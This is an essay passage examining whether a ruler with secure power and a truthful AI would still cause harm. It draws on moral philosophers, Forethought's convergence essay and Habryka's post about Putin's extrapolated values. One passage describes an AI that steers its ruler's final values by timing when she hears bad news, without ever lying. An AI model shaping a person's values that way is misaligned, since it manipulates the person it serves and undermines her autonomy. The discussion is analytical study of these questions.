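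An apathetic ruler could cause as many deaths as a malicious one. Such a ruler may read that a province is starving, agree that this is dreadful, and do nothing.

Defenders have several replies. Tenenbaum points out that "good" here need not mean morally good, so a psychopath who cares nothing for morality is no counterexample as long as he sees some good in what he does. Another reply addresses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who loses and feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, though he sees no value in doing so. If a desire is a way things appear to someone rather than a belief, hitting the opponent can appear good to the player even while he believes it isn't. Tenenbaum compares this to an optical illusion in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad* goes further and defends an "attitude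 version" of the thesis, on which wanting something is itself a way of treating it as good, much as believing something is a way of treating it as true. A person could then want something while thinking of it as bad.

These replies may save the guise of the good, but they give little support to premise 1. If revenge only has to seem good in some way to the man who takes it, he needn't be wrong about anything. If desires resemble optical illusions, they may survive correction, just as the lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. Even Joseph Raz, who defends the guise of the good in *The Guise of the Bad*, treats it as a separate question whether a person with no relevant false beliefs can do something because of the features that make it bad.

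Critics also raise a dilemma, which Tenenbaum reports. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, then people plainly pursue other things as well. If it means whatever people aim at, the thesis is trivially true. Some defenders look for a meaning in between. The optimist also needs a meaning that allows a cruel ruler to be wrong about what is good and a well-informed adviser to show him that he is.

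### The dictator's son

Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) has an example that fits this question well. Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country, is very fond of his son JoJo. He gives JoJo a special education and lets the boy watch him at work each day. JoJo admires his father and comes to share his values. As an adult he has people jailed and tortured on a whim, and when he reflects on whether he wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly does.

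Wolf used JoJo to argue against the theory that people are responsible for whatever expresses their deepest selves. JoJo's cruelty expresses his deepest self, but she thinks he isn't responsible for it because he isn't sane, in the sense that his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that data on ordinary people's intuitions do not seem to support her claim about him. But people can disagree about whether to blame JoJo and still agree about what he knows.

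A ruler who tortures his prisoners knows that they are in pain, and he may know that they have done nothing to deserve it. But he fails to grasp that their pain is a reason to stop. If this means he lacks a belief, it is a moral belief. An anti-realist might say that he lacks no belief and simply cares about different things.

A truthful AI could still tell the ruler things he hasn't heard, such as that he has his values only because his father trained him in them. This might shake him, but he might also be grateful for what he considers a good education. Kind people learned a lot of their kindness from their parents too, and few give it up when somebody points this out.

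The AI could also make JoJo feel what his prisoners feel. This arguably counts as information, since he has watched torture many times without undergoing it. The experience might horrify him, or it might give him ideas for new tortures. If it made him kinder, it would probably do so by awakening some sympathy that his father had failed to stamp out, so the result would depend on how much sympathy he had left.

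Extrapolating JoJo's values doesn't obviously help either, because he wants to be like his father and would be horrified to learn that he was going soft. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, would be horrified that he had killed from hatred.

### Two kinds of false belief

JoJo is a counterexample to premise 1 if "belief" covers only matters of fact, such as how large the harvest was or who planted the bomb, because he does terrible things without any important factual error. If "belief" also covers moral beliefs, he fits the premise well, because he wrongly believes that torturing people on a whim is acceptable.

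The factual version of premise 1 is a bold claim that investigators can test by asking what someone knew, when they knew it and whether they behaved differently after learning more. A capable AI could also fix the problem it describes, at least for a ruler who listens.

The moral version is much easier to defend. Most people who order a massacre think it is justified, or at least not seriously wrong, and anyone who condemns the massacre will say that this belief is false. But the moral version gives less reason for optimism, because no list of facts about the victims' suffering will logically force a ruler to conclude that it matters. He may change his mind anyway, as people sometimes do when they see the results of what they ordered, but that depends on his psychology. Whether people's moral beliefs converge as they learn more is a further question.

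The two versions are easy to confuse, but the optimist needs the same kind of belief in both premises. Premise 1 sounds plausible in the moral version, since nearly every tyrant had appalling moral beliefs. Premise 2, that a capable AI corrects false beliefs, sounds plausible for factual beliefs, such as those about harvests and bombs. An optimist who uses the moral version throughout has to explain how the AI would correct a moral belief, and why an AI whose job is to serve the ruler would try.

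Many beliefs mix factual and moral claims. A ruler who calls a minority "parasites" may believe that they pay no taxes and that people who pay no taxes deserve to starve. An AI can use tax records to check the first belief but not the second.

### Correcting the facts

We can test whether a ruler's harmful act depended on false beliefs by imagining him with every relevant factual error corrected and everything else unchanged, including what he wants for its own sake. If he would no longer do it, the errors were necessary for the harm. If he would still do it, the harm had some other source, whatever reasons he gives in public.

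Whether correcting a false belief changes what a person wants can depend on when the correction comes. If the religious zealot had lost his faith at twenty, he might never have wanted sinners in hell, but by sixty he may want this even without the belief. The later case is the relevant one for a ruler who already has an AI.

A ruler may also hold a false belief because it suits him. He says that a minority are spies, and when the AI shows that they aren't, he says that they are spreading disease. If he has a new reason ready each time, his wish to be rid of them probably came before the beliefs. Correcting one belief wouldn't reveal this, so the test has to include correcting the beliefs that replace it.

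Correcting a ruler's false beliefs can make him act worse. He might leave a neighbouring country alone only because he overestimates its army. If he learned the army's real strength, he would start a war. True beliefs help people get what they want, and that is good for everyone else only if they want fairly decent things.

Three invented rulers show how differently the test can turn out. In each case, the harvest is 7 million tonnes of grain, and the government takes 4 million to sell abroad. That leaves the peasants 3 million, half of what they need to get through the winter.

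Ada's officials exaggerated the harvest, so she thinks it was 10 million tonnes, which would leave the peasants exactly enough grain. When her AI tells her the true figure, she cancels the sale and sends the grain back. She had always wanted the peasants to eat, so the factual version of premise 1 is true of her. If her officials lied because she used to punish anyone who brought bad news, she shares the blame, but an AI that reports bad news anyway would still solve the problem.

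Bram knows that the harvest was 7 million tonnes. He wants the money for an opera house and doesn't much care what happens to the peasants, so better figures wouldn't change his decision. His AI could warn him that hungry people riot, which would have worried an ordinary king, but Bram's power is secure. He may think that peasants don't matter, which is a moral error. Or he may be more like Stocker's listless people, and agree that somebody ought to feed the peasants but be unable to take any interest. In that case he has no false belief, factual or moral. He might still readily agree to feed them, because a superintelligence could supply both the opera house and the bread, but their survival would depend on that abundance and on somebody asking him.

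Cass takes the grain because she likes to see village elders kneel and beg for it. She knows how hungry they are, and a more detailed report would probably add to her enjoyment. Abundance doesn't help, since she would need to create a shortage before anyone begged her to relieve it. Only facts about herself might stop her. Perhaps she dominates people because she expects it to make her happy, when it actually leaves her bored and lonely. If so, she may give it up once she learns this, as Socrates would predict. But if domination does make her happy, or if she wants it for its own sake, she has made no factual mistake. Laboratory research on sadism could help show how many people are like her. Even convincing her that humiliating people is wrong might not stop her, because she could enjoy it more for that reason, as Augustine did when he stole the pears.

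## Whether ideal reflection leads people to the same values

Cass knows how hungry the village elders are, so any mistake she is making must be about what matters. An optimist may hope that she will discover it once she has a superintelligent tutor and a few centuries to think. Premise 3 is a weaker claim, because it covers only well-meaning people, and Cass may not be one. But it relies on the same idea, that careful thought makes people's values more alike. Several philosophers have explained why this might happen, and others have described people whose values would not change however long they thought.

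### Theories that predict agreement

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth imagined a judge who knows every non-moral fact and can vividly picture all of them at once, including what it is like to be each person affected. This ideal observer has no favourites or grudges, never contradicts himself, and is otherwise a normal human being. According to Firth, to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it.

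Ideal observers should agree more than ordinary people do, because they lack the usual causes of quarrels. If a landlord and a tenant each felt the other's worries as sharply as their own, and neither cared which of them won, they would have little to argue about. But Firth makes impartiality part of his definition of an ideal observer. An AI that extrapolates the prime minister's wishes can't remove her fondness for her own family and country unless she would want it to. Ideal observers might still disagree, since normal people differ in temperament. If one approved of an act and another disapproved, the act would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition.

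In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tries to get agreement from rationality alone. On his account, a person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberating well. Deliberating well includes looking for general desires that would explain and justify her particular ones, and giving up the particular ones that don't fit. Smith thinks that when people argue about reasons, they assume all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He is somewhat encouraged that moral argument often does bring people to agree. But he leaves open whether fully rational people would agree completely, and he accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind people argue about.

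Suppose the prime minister wants her own children to be fed and doesn't care about children across the border. When she looks for a more general desire behind this one, she may find that she wants no child to go hungry, which would commit her to caring about the foreign children too. Or she may find that she wants whatever is hers to thrive. Both general desires are consistent and would justify her original wish. Smith needs good deliberation to favour the first, so good deliberation has to involve more than consistency.

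Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argues that three rival moral theories support the same principles once each is in its best form. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit's central argument runs roughly as follows:

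1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Some principles would make things go best, from an impartial point of view, if everyone accepted them.
3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles, and nobody's other reasons, such as self-interest, decisively outweigh them.
4. Nothing much worse would pass the test, because the people who did badly under it would have both impartial and selfish reasons to refuse.
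5. So the Kantian test picks out the rule consequentialist's principles.

Parfit also argues that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so contractualists should accept them too. He describes Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Susan Wolf, who devised the JoJo example, replies in a commentary in *On What Matters* that each tradition may be right about something even if no single principle underlies them all.

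Even if Parfit has shown that theories agree, it doesn't follow that people will. Step 3 is about what people could rationally choose, and he thought it was often just as rational to put oneself first. So the prime minister could accept the whole argument and still rationally keep her palace.

Parfit also predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and escaped all distorting influences. He admitted that this could turn out to be false, and that deep disagreement under such conditions would make it hard to believe that people can recognise moral truths. But whether the prediction can be tested depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Bribery and drunkenness clearly count. If a strict religious upbringing is counted because people who had one keep disagreeing with Parfit, the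 prediction can no longer turn out to be false.

### The coherent Caligula

Gilbert Harman doubted that moral reasons apply to everyone. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting members of the "family" and despising everybody else. His job is to kill a bank manager, and arguments that he ought not to would only amuse him. Harman thinks that telling someone what he ought to do makes sense only if he shares the moral understanding behind it, and the killer doesn't. Other people can still think him evil and try to stop him.

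Harman also suggested that shared moral understandings come from unspoken bargaining between stronger and weaker people. This would explain why most people think it much worse to harm a stranger than to refuse to help one. Rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, but the rich would lose more than they gained from a strong duty to help, so they accept only a weak one. If he is right, a ruler with secure power no longer needs the bargain that her morality came from. She may keep her old scruples out of habit, but she would have centuries to reflect on their purpose.

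Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. In a later paper he gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. People may call him selfish, sexist or brutal, but Williams denied that he must therefore have a reason to be nicer to her. He accepted that deliberation can change what people want, for instance when they vividly imagine the outcome. Smith and Williams both hold roughly that reasons depend on what someone would want after thinking well, but they disagree about whether people who start with different motives would then want the same things.

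Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, a man who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the non-moral facts, and his values fit together perfectly. Street's form of constructivism holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts. She therefore accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people and that he is making no mistake.

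This sounds absurd to most people. According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's answer is that people have to set aside their linguistic intuitions. On Street's theory, saying that Caligula "has reason" to torture people only describes what follows from his values, even though it sounds like making excuses for him, and everyone else may have excellent reasons to lock him up.

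Her title refers to an example of Parfit's, which the forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also discusses. A man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that if the man's preferences switch back at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war.

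Parfit considered this indifference plainly irrational, while Street thinks a strange enough creature could have it without any error. The forum post is closer to Parfit's view and uses the example to question whether any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, since a very intelligent person might realize that Tuesdays are no different from other days. If so, reflection might also change a ruler who cares about everyone except one despised minority, because she too makes an exception that she may be unable to justify. Caligula's case is harder because he enjoys everyone's pain and makes no such exception.

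He shows that knowledge and consistency don't logically guarantee decent values, but not that any actual person would end up like him. People who enjoy cruelty usually also want friends, admiration or a clear conscience, and an AI helping them to reflect could appeal to those wants.

### What each side has to assume

A moral realist who expects convergence must assume that there are moral facts, that people can discover them, and that discovering them changes what people want. Street challenges the second assumption in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She points out that natural selection has had a large influence on what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values it produced were true. A realist could reply that selection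 favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but a simpler explanation is that looking after children keeps them alive, whether or not it is right.

A superintelligence might have the same problem. It could reason far better than people do, but if it took their moral intuitions as its data, its conclusions would still reflect whatever effects selection had on those intuitions.

The third requirement raises the question of what sort of fact could change a ruler's mind. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that realism about value requires almost nothing beyond a sensible view of facts in general. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that this sort of realism requires little, but replies that realists have also wanted what Gibbard calls "conclusive to-be-doneness", a property that settles what to do. Caligula could learn a moral fact that lacks this property,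 as he might learn the rules of a foreign religion, and carry on as before. Reflection would reform him only if it turned up a moral fact that settles what to do.

An anti-realist who expects convergence has to explain it by human nature, since they can't appeal to moral facts. People would have to be similar enough at the start, and reflection would have to shrink their remaining differences or at least not magnify them. Psychologists could in principle find out whether reflection has this effect.

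### How the route changes the destination

Reflection might magnify small differences if each step changes the person who takes the next one. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) describes how this could happen to him. He wants to be more altruistic, so he becomes someone who values other people more. The second Armstrong wants to be more altruistic still, and makes himself perfectly altruistic towards people and kinder to animals. The third sees no good reason to rank people above animals. The fourth worries that sentience is hard to define, so he extends his concern to all living things. The fifth can't find a sharp line between living and non-living things, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth sees beauty in everything. The seventh is appalled that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that he should destroy all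 life and keep the remaining objects unchanged.

Armstrong thinks it is possible that he would end up there, though he doesn't claim that he would. He thinks he wouldn't owe the seventh Armstrong obedience just because that version grew out of him. He says torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody thinks he should defer to those. If his initial and later values conflict greatly, he wants the initial ones to win.

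A reader objected in the comments that an eighteenth-century white man might use this veto to refuse to consider rights for black people, on the ground that rights for women would be next. He would be wrong to stop there, even though he had correctly predicted where the argument led. Another reader suggested letting the first Armstrong debate the seventh, and accepting the new values only if the first was persuaded. But somebody would then have to decide which methods of persuasion are fair, since a superintelligent debater could win by something close to hypnosis. Yudkowsky joked about the same problem. He imagined giving the story to a young AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it.

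The order of experiences matters too. One of Armstrong's readers observed that nobody can take in all knowledge at once, so an AI has to choose what to tell people and when. The same person might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

A small model shows how both effects work. Let *v* be a person's concern for others, from 0 for none to 1 for full concern. Each round of reflection replaces *v* with

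*v* + *v*(1 − *v*)(*v* − 0.3).

Concern grows when it is above 0.3 and shrinks when it is below. A person who cares a fair amount might seek out other people's stories and grow fonder of them, while someone who cares only a little might spend the time working out why they deserve what they get. Concern stays constant at 0, 0.3 and 1, but any small change from 0.3 makes it keep rising or falling.

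| Starting concern | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three people follow the same rule without a mistake, but the two who start at 0.4 and 0.6 end up alike, and the one who starts at 0.2 ends up their opposite.

Suppose the person who starts at 0.4 suffers a betrayal that lowers her concern by 0.15. If it happens before she starts reflecting, she drops to 0.25 and sinks towards 0. If it happens after five rounds of reflection, she drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and still climbs to 1. The timing alone determines whether her concern ends up near 0 or reaches 1. An AI that decides when its ruler hears bad news could therefore determine her final values without ever telling her anything false.

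In this model, not everyone converges, but well-meaning people do if "well-meaning" means starting at 0.4 or above. Somebody could check who meets that standard by measuring people before they reflect. But this report counts anyone with some goodwill as well-meaning, which includes a person at 0.2, so premise 3 is false in this model. Raising the standard to 0.4 would make premise 3 true but premise 4 harder to defend, because fewer possible rulers would meet it.

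The claim that well-meaning people converge becomes true by definition if we say that people who turned out badly were never well-meaning. Nobody could then use it to predict what the prime minister will do, because nobody can find out whether she is well-meaning until she has finished reflecting. Believers in the convergence of good people may redefine "well-meaning" this way without noticing, whenever they hear of a kind person who reasoned his way to something dreadful and decide that his kindness was never real.

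The numbers are invented, and real people's values vary in more than one respect, so two people could both reach 1 and still disagree badly. The inquisitor might score very high on concern for the heretics he burns, but he needs a different idea of what is good for them.

Convergence can also reveal more about the method of reflection than about morality. In the comments, Armstrong noted that if an extrapolation process has only a few possible endpoints, the process determines the result more than the starting values do. Another reader replied that having few endpoints might instead mean there is an objective morality. Agreement alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because a process that made everyone care about rocks would also produce agreement.

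### Extrapolated Romans

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares warns against locking in the moral opinions of any person, company or nation, or even of humanity today. He asks readers to imagine the Romans locking in their morals two thousand years ago. In the discussion, somebody asked why this wouldn't have been a great success for a Roman with Roman values. Another participant replied that it would be like a five-year-old locking in what he wants to be when he grows up. He said that Roman values wouldn't survive reflection, but that he would happily lock in *extrapolated* Roman values because he didn't expect them to differ much from anyone else's. He admitted that this argument was extremely handwavy.

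An objector pointed out that Rome's later history is no evidence that ancient Romans would have become modern liberals through reflection. Modern Italians don't hold ancient Roman values, but conquest, migration and religious conversion change a country's values without anyone thinking harder. If one country conquers another, the losers' great-grandchildren may share the conquerors' values, whatever the losers would have concluded on reflection. He also suspected that people who expect Romans to become modern liberals may be designing the imagined process of reflection so that it always produces that result.

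Slavery is a fair test of whether reflection leads people to the same values. Some ancient defenders of slavery believed that certain people were natural slaves, and an AI could correct a Roman who thought so. But Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law, describes slavery as contrary to nature, and the empire still practised it. A slave owner who agreed with the textbook already accepted human equality, but to free his slaves he also had to care more about them than about his income. If machines could do the work, he might readily free his slaves, unless he enjoyed mastery for its own sake, as Cass does.

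The participant who defended "it shouldn't matter who does the job" expected people to agree widely on questions like whether to enslave people, and less on matters of taste, like whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. He considers Catholicism false and didn't expect it to survive reflection, so he saw no lasting conflict between a Catholic's extrapolated values and a utilitarian's.

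Carlsmith looks at disagreements that fit neither group. Yudkowsky has argued that a future could lose nearly all its value by getting one thing wrong. His examples include repeating a single perfect experience forever without boredom, and putting everyone in machines that give them wonderful illusions. Carlsmith replies that some of his own friends would be content with such futures. If they still felt that way after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would be hardly better than an AI that makes paperclips. Neither side is obviously cruel or ill-informed, and each wants to decide what fills the universe.

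Carlsmith uses an argument called extremal Goodhart to explain why similar moral outlooks may favour very different outcomes when a superintelligence acts on them. People formed these outlooks by thinking about ordinary choices, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest by one of them. The option it finds could be no better than a random one by the standards of another outlook. People usually raise this argument against AI systems whose values are slightly wrong. Carlsmith asks what would stop it from applying to other people, and even to utilitarians who disagree only about which exact kind of pleasure is best.

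Taken far enough, this reasoning would leave each person able to trust only themselves, and perhaps only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism and doesn't endorse it. The defender of convergence replied that some correlations do hold at extremes, and that people have come to agree about a good deal of morality even though modern life is already extreme compared with the conditions in which humans evolved.

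This reply is somewhat convincing in the Roman case, especially about other people's suffering, since Romans and modern people both know what pain is and most of them can feel pity. It gives much less reason to think that a Roman and a modern utilitarian would want the same number of people to exist, the same balance of pleasure and achievement, or the same place for the gods.

Another participant pointed out that the answer depends on what the AI extrapolates. If it takes only the mental features that all humans share and works out what would suit creatures with those features, the Roman and the prime minister get the same future by design. They probably get different futures if it starts from one particular person's mind. But a ruler who wanted an AI of her own would have no reason to build the first kind, because it would serve humanity in general.

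### Agreeing, being right and caring

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the most thorough case against expecting convergence. They ask whether, if humanity survives and avoids early lock-in, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They note that if so, even a global dictatorship could turn out very well, and that a surprising number of people who read drafts believed this.

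Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for people who want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be, and who would change course if they learned they were wrong. They don't think many people are like this at present. Someone might devote her life to fighting poverty, for example, and not care whether something else would be better.

Today's moral agreement is little reason to expect that reflection would lead people to the same values, according to the essay. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. Once technology has provided plenty of both, people with different ideals start to want different things. A life designed for maximum pleasure, for example, might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which is a poor life in the view of anyone who thinks that well-being consists in satisfying preferences.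 People also conform because they face pressure when they disagree. The essay gives the example of the Mormon Church. Its president received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

A third worry is that people may agree now only because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Forethought's essay models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so walking a hundred times as long leaves them about ten times as far apart. The model assumes that reflection doesn't draw people towards particular values, so it can't show that this is true, but it does show that present agreement is poor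 evidence that reflection will lead people to the same values.

The record of moral progress doesn't prove that ideal reflection would lead people to the same values. Everyone's values come from recent history, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain about servitude.

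Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider the question separately under moral realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so they might not want to follow it. On one view of moral belief, anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel some pull against it. People who suspected that the moral truth would require them to give up a lot could then avoid learning it. On the rival view, people can believe an act is wrong and feel no pull against it, so they could all learn the truth and ignore it. Many people already do something like this when they agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

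If anti-realism is true, people would have no independent moral truth to converge on, and their starting points would leave too much undecided for them to reach the same values. Even two committed utilitarians would have to settle what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. People also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions, what to do when their wishes conflict, and how far they are willing to move from where they began. Some readers of the essay's drafts replied that after reflection they would simply want other people to get what those people want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

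This argument depends on a demanding standard. A companion essay holds that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so anything short of near-perfect agreement loses most of it. Someone who would be satisfied with a world free of torture and famine can accept the whole argument about pleasure and brains and still feel fairly safe under a reflective ruler. The claim about motivation should worry her more, because it applies to simple moral truths as well as strange ones. A ruler may know that she ought to release her prisoners and still not be motivated to do it.

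A ruler with a superintelligent adviser wouldn't necessarily use it to reconsider his values. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. People might also reject what their wiser selves would tell them. Forethought's essay gives the example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would see no justification for favouring his partner over a stranger. Few people would think worse of him, but a ruler can ignore much better advice in the same way.

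Great wealth gives more reason for hope, because selfish wants usually run out, while the wish to help others can use almost any amount of money. Suppose a ruler spends *x* on herself and *y* on other people, and her satisfaction is 100 ln *x* + *y*. She spends money on herself until *x* = 100, when another unit would bring her no more satisfaction than giving it away. With 1,000 units she gives away 900, and with a million she gives away 999,900. But if she also wants shrines to herself, and each unit spent on them always adds 2 to her satisfaction, she gives nothing away however rich she is, because shrines always satisfy her more than charity. Forethought's essay mentions shrines and collections of galaxies as examples of selfish wants that never run out.

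The behaviour of today's rich people is mildly discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Donations may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires spend, excluding what they reinvest.

### Trade between people who still disagree

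Moorhouse and MacAskill think general convergence is unlikely, so they put more hope in trade. A small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, might reach the right values and bargain with everyone else. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as the universe can hold, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might together build a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

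Trade works best between people who care about different things. An environmentalist and a worshipper can each give up what matters less to them, but two people who care only about worshipping different gods have little to exchange. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse suggests a real dispute that might suit a compromise. Some people think a great future must stay recognisably human, and others want humanity to give way to radically different successors. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe but may disagree profoundly about what should follow.

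Threats could ruin all this. Suppose people use 99 per cent of resources to create good things and 1 per cent to carry out the worst threats they have made. If suffering counts as much as happiness, little is lost. But if it counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than an empty one. MacAskill used to think the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent.

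Trade offers much less hope when power is concentrated. Forethought's essay lists concentrated power as an obstacle because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. A single ruler also has nobody to trade with. Carlsmith notes that people have never shared one set of values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what each would do as a superintelligent dictator. The prime minister's subjects have no such protection, and they have nothing to offer that her AI couldn't make or seize. She may still set aside a galaxy for people who disagree with her, but only if she already wants to.

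## What a ruler would do with secure power and a truthful AI

Habryka and Herd both think the prime minister's subjects would probably still do well, but they imagine different AIs. Habryka's April post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, is about extrapolated values. He imagines Putin with everything he wants and no threat to his rule, free to make himself wiser and learn any fact he likes. Herd, writing in August, imagines an AI that only follows orders. It tells the ruler the truth when she asks, but she has to do her own reflecting, over decades or centuries.

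A ruler who doesn't stop to think is therefore a bigger problem for Herd. Habryka admits that in most worlds where Putin ended up in charge, things would go much more stupidly than in his example, and says his argument isn't about those worlds.

Neither writer wants a dictator. Habryka would prefer an AI that served his own values, and he thinks it is important to include a broad range of people. Herd would rather nobody built a superintelligence until people understood it better. They are asking how bad a single ruler would be compared with other possible outcomes.

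### Cruelty that serves a purpose

Habryka thinks dictators do much of what makes them look evil in order to stay in power. A leader who depends on a small group of backers has to buy them off, crush his rivals and repress everyone else, even if he doesn't want to. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. If he had an AI that no general could overthrow, he could stop. He probably loves being admired, but people don't have to suffer to admire him, and they may well admire him less if they do.

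He also thinks people exaggerate how wicked foreign leaders are, because every nation makes villains of its enemies' leaders and getting to the top depends mainly on competence. He guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90 per cent of people. Some arithmetic shows how this could be true of someone so powerful. Picking one person out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the field. If seventeen questions select for skill and three for ruthlessness, the winner is extraordinarily skilled but only somewhere in the most ruthless eighth of the population. The split is invented, and it assumes that skill and ruthlessness are unrelated. One critic objected that they overlap in politics, because a dictator's paranoia helps him survive palace plots.

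In May, someone replying to Habryka argued that monsters are more common among the powerful, because people on the way up often have to choose between hurting someone and missing a chance. One reader countered that baseball players have to run to get on base, but those who love running have no special advantage because it takes time away from hitting. The reader argued that a politician who enjoyed hurting his rivals would likewise waste effort on it and get a bad reputation.

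This is fairly convincing about sadists, though the same reader agreed that some of them might seek power as an outlet. But it isn't evidence against indifference. A career that requires hurting people favours those who don't mind doing it, so it should produce more rulers like Bram, who sold the peasants' grain to pay for an opera house, than like Cass, who took it to make the elders beg.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's post, worries about rulers like Cass. Ruthenis thinks plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake and get a pleasure from terrorising someone that admiration can't give them, and that many also like having a group they are allowed to treat badly. In a world built to suit such people, the victims' suffering would be the whole purpose.

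Another commenter suggested that a sadist may want only the feeling of power, which an AI could supply without a victim. His test was whether someone would still want a thing if it stopped feeling good. Parents look after their children even when it's miserable, but a sadist who felt awful every time he humiliated someone would probably stop. Habryka didn't use this argument to defend his own view. He thought the same reasoning could turn every wish into a wish for a pleasant feeling, and he would be surprised if most people settled for the feeling alone.

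He relies on such people being rare. He puts the chance that Putin has a real taste for torture at about 3 per cent, and is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin wouldn't fill the future with people to terrorise. He says that reports of such tastes in foreign leaders almost always turn out to be propaganda. These are one person's guesses. Ruthenis knows roughly the same facts and would prefer human extinction to Putin with a superintelligence.

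### Cows, admirers and enemies

A ruler might cause a lot of suffering without wanting any, as people who eat cheap meat do. Habryka expects a superintelligence to design things so that they don't suffer. He thinks the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing. He thinks much the same about minds that an AI makes for other jobs, such as admiring the ruler or losing battles to him. Suffering probably evolved because it was useful to animals, and a mind built from scratch for another purpose wouldn't need it. If some suffering remained, a ruler who cared about it even slightly could have the AI find a way to avoid it.

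This is plausible for meat, because hardly anyone wants their food to come from a conscious animal. It is less plausible for admirers. An AI could give Cass a village of puppets that kneel on command, but she may want real elders who feel afraid. The more a ruler cares whether other people's feelings are genuine, the less the cow argument applies. The argument also depends on a guess about where suffering comes from, and nobody knows whether a mind can do complicated work without suffering.

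Habryka considers revenge the strongest objection he has heard, but he answers that revenge usually stays small. A ruler who hates Bob can keep Bob on Earth and torture him forever, and do the same to thousands of other enemies. That would be horrible, but Habryka thinks galaxies full of happy people would outweigh it. For the harm to outweigh the good, the ruler would have to create trillions of new Bobs, which Habryka thinks would take very unusual ideas about what it means to hurt Bob. A fanatic might do it, but Habryka doubts that fanatics stay in power for long, because ruling takes a mind that works properly.

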